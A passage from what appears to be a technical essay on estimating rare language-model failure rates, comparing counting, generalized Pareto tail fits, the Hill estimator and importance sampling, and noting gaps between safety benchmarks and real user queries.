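Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, calculated how much such assumptions can reduce the data needed. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% of its true value at least 95% of the time, counting needs about 480 million samples. If the scores have an exponential distribution with an unknown scale, their formula gives about 150,000. If the scores are normal and the evaluator already knows their standard deviation, about 20,000 are enough.

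Extrapolating from a fitted distribution saves samples only if the distribution family is right. Ahn and colleagues fitted two distributions to data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The probability of exceeding 16.3 was about four in a million under the normal fit and about 1,000 times higher under the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fit.

### Two views of peaks over threshold

Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, proposed peaks over threshold for simulations in which importance sampling is impractical. In one test, the score was the average of ten standard normal numbers, and the event was a score of at least 1.5. The true probability is 1.05 per million. They estimated it 1,000 times with each method, using a million samples each time:

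| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| GPD fitted to the top 1% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| GPD fitted to the top 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| GPD fitted to the top 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Importance sampling | 1.05 | 0.002 |

The GPD fits trade bias against noise, as usual, and their average estimate is 44% too low at the lowest threshold. Counting returned zero in over 30% of the trials. Bai and colleagues found that the GPD had a similar advantage over counting for a classifier of handwritten digits, where random noise changed the classification about once in a million tries. The advantage was greater for some heavy-tailed scores, where counting would have needed 25 times as many samples to match the GPD's precision.

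Peaks-over-threshold extrapolation became inaccurate for a rarer target. For an event with a probability of 1.3 in ten billion, about 8,000 times rarer than one in a million, the fits to the top 0.1% had a median estimate about 70 times too low and an average more than four times too high. Importance sampling was still accurate to within 1%. In the ChatGPT example, the extrapolation ratio is 2.5 million.

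Ahn and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion: counting may be preferable to extreme value methods for probabilities as low as one in a million. Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Bai and colleagues wanted less noise than counting and an estimate of roughly the right size. None of the GPD fits in the table comes close to being within 10% of the truth 95% of the time, and neither does counting with a million samples.

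The choice of estimator matters even more. Bai and colleagues fitted the GPD by maximum likelihood. Ahn and colleagues estimated ξ with a version of the Hill estimator that chooses k automatically, and then calculated the scale from the average exceedance. As we saw earlier, the Hill estimator has second-order bias even when the scores follow a GPD exactly. This bias affects the number of samples they require, which grows like

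(log(1/p)/δ)^((1 + 2ξ)/ξ),

where δ is the permitted relative error. For ξ = 0.5, the exponent is 4. With p at one in a million and δ at 10%, the expression is about 360 million before any constants, close to the cost of counting. Without the bias, the exponent would be 2 and the expression about 19,000. Using the large-sample variances for maximum likelihood, an evaluator would need roughly 430,000 samples from an exact GPD with ξ = 0.5, about a thousandth of the number that counting requires. The poor result for exact GPD data therefore comes mainly from the Hill estimator.

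Threshold bias remains a problem when the scores only approach a GPD. Ahn and colleagues also simulated scores whose tail contains a logarithmic factor. Adding 1 to these scores gives the log-gamma distribution discussed earlier, for which ρ is zero. Even with more than a billion samples, no threshold they tried gave an estimate within 10% of a probability of about one in a million. Part of the error again comes from the Hill estimator, whose bias shrinks very slowly for such a tail. A GPD that matches the tail's height, slope and curvature does better. For a true rate of one per million, it gives 1.6 per million when matched at the one-in-100 score and 1.05 per million when matched at the one-in-10,000 score.

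An evaluator with a billion samples does not need to extrapolate to estimate a failure rate of one in a million. Counting would find about 1,000 failures, with a relative standard error of 3%. With 10,000 queries, counting would find no failures 99% of the time. Counting is sound for evaluators who can run enough queries to observe hundreds of failures. For others, the work of Ahn and colleagues is a reason to distrust any extrapolated rate reported with high precision.

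### Why queries are harder than outputs

Importance sampling works well for outputs because the exact probability of anything a language model writes can be computed. Nobody can compute the probability of the queries that users will send. Wu and Hilton could calculate weights because they invented an input distribution with independent tokens. A red team can find dangerous queries, but it cannot weight them without knowing how often users would send similar ones.

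Existing benchmarks do not fill this gap. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another safety benchmark, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries represent ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

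An evaluator with a sample of real traffic can still combine the two approaches. Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probability of each sampled query, and a fitted tail can extend those estimates to rarer queries. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues in this way, but did not test this. At 500 outputs per query, a sample of 1,000 queries would take 500,000 outputs. The combination would also replace the fixed answers that Jones and colleagues used in most experiments with a direct estimate of harmful behaviour in any wording. The evaluator would still have to check the less safe model's coverage, because any failure it misses lowers the scores of the affected queries and changes the tail fitted to them.
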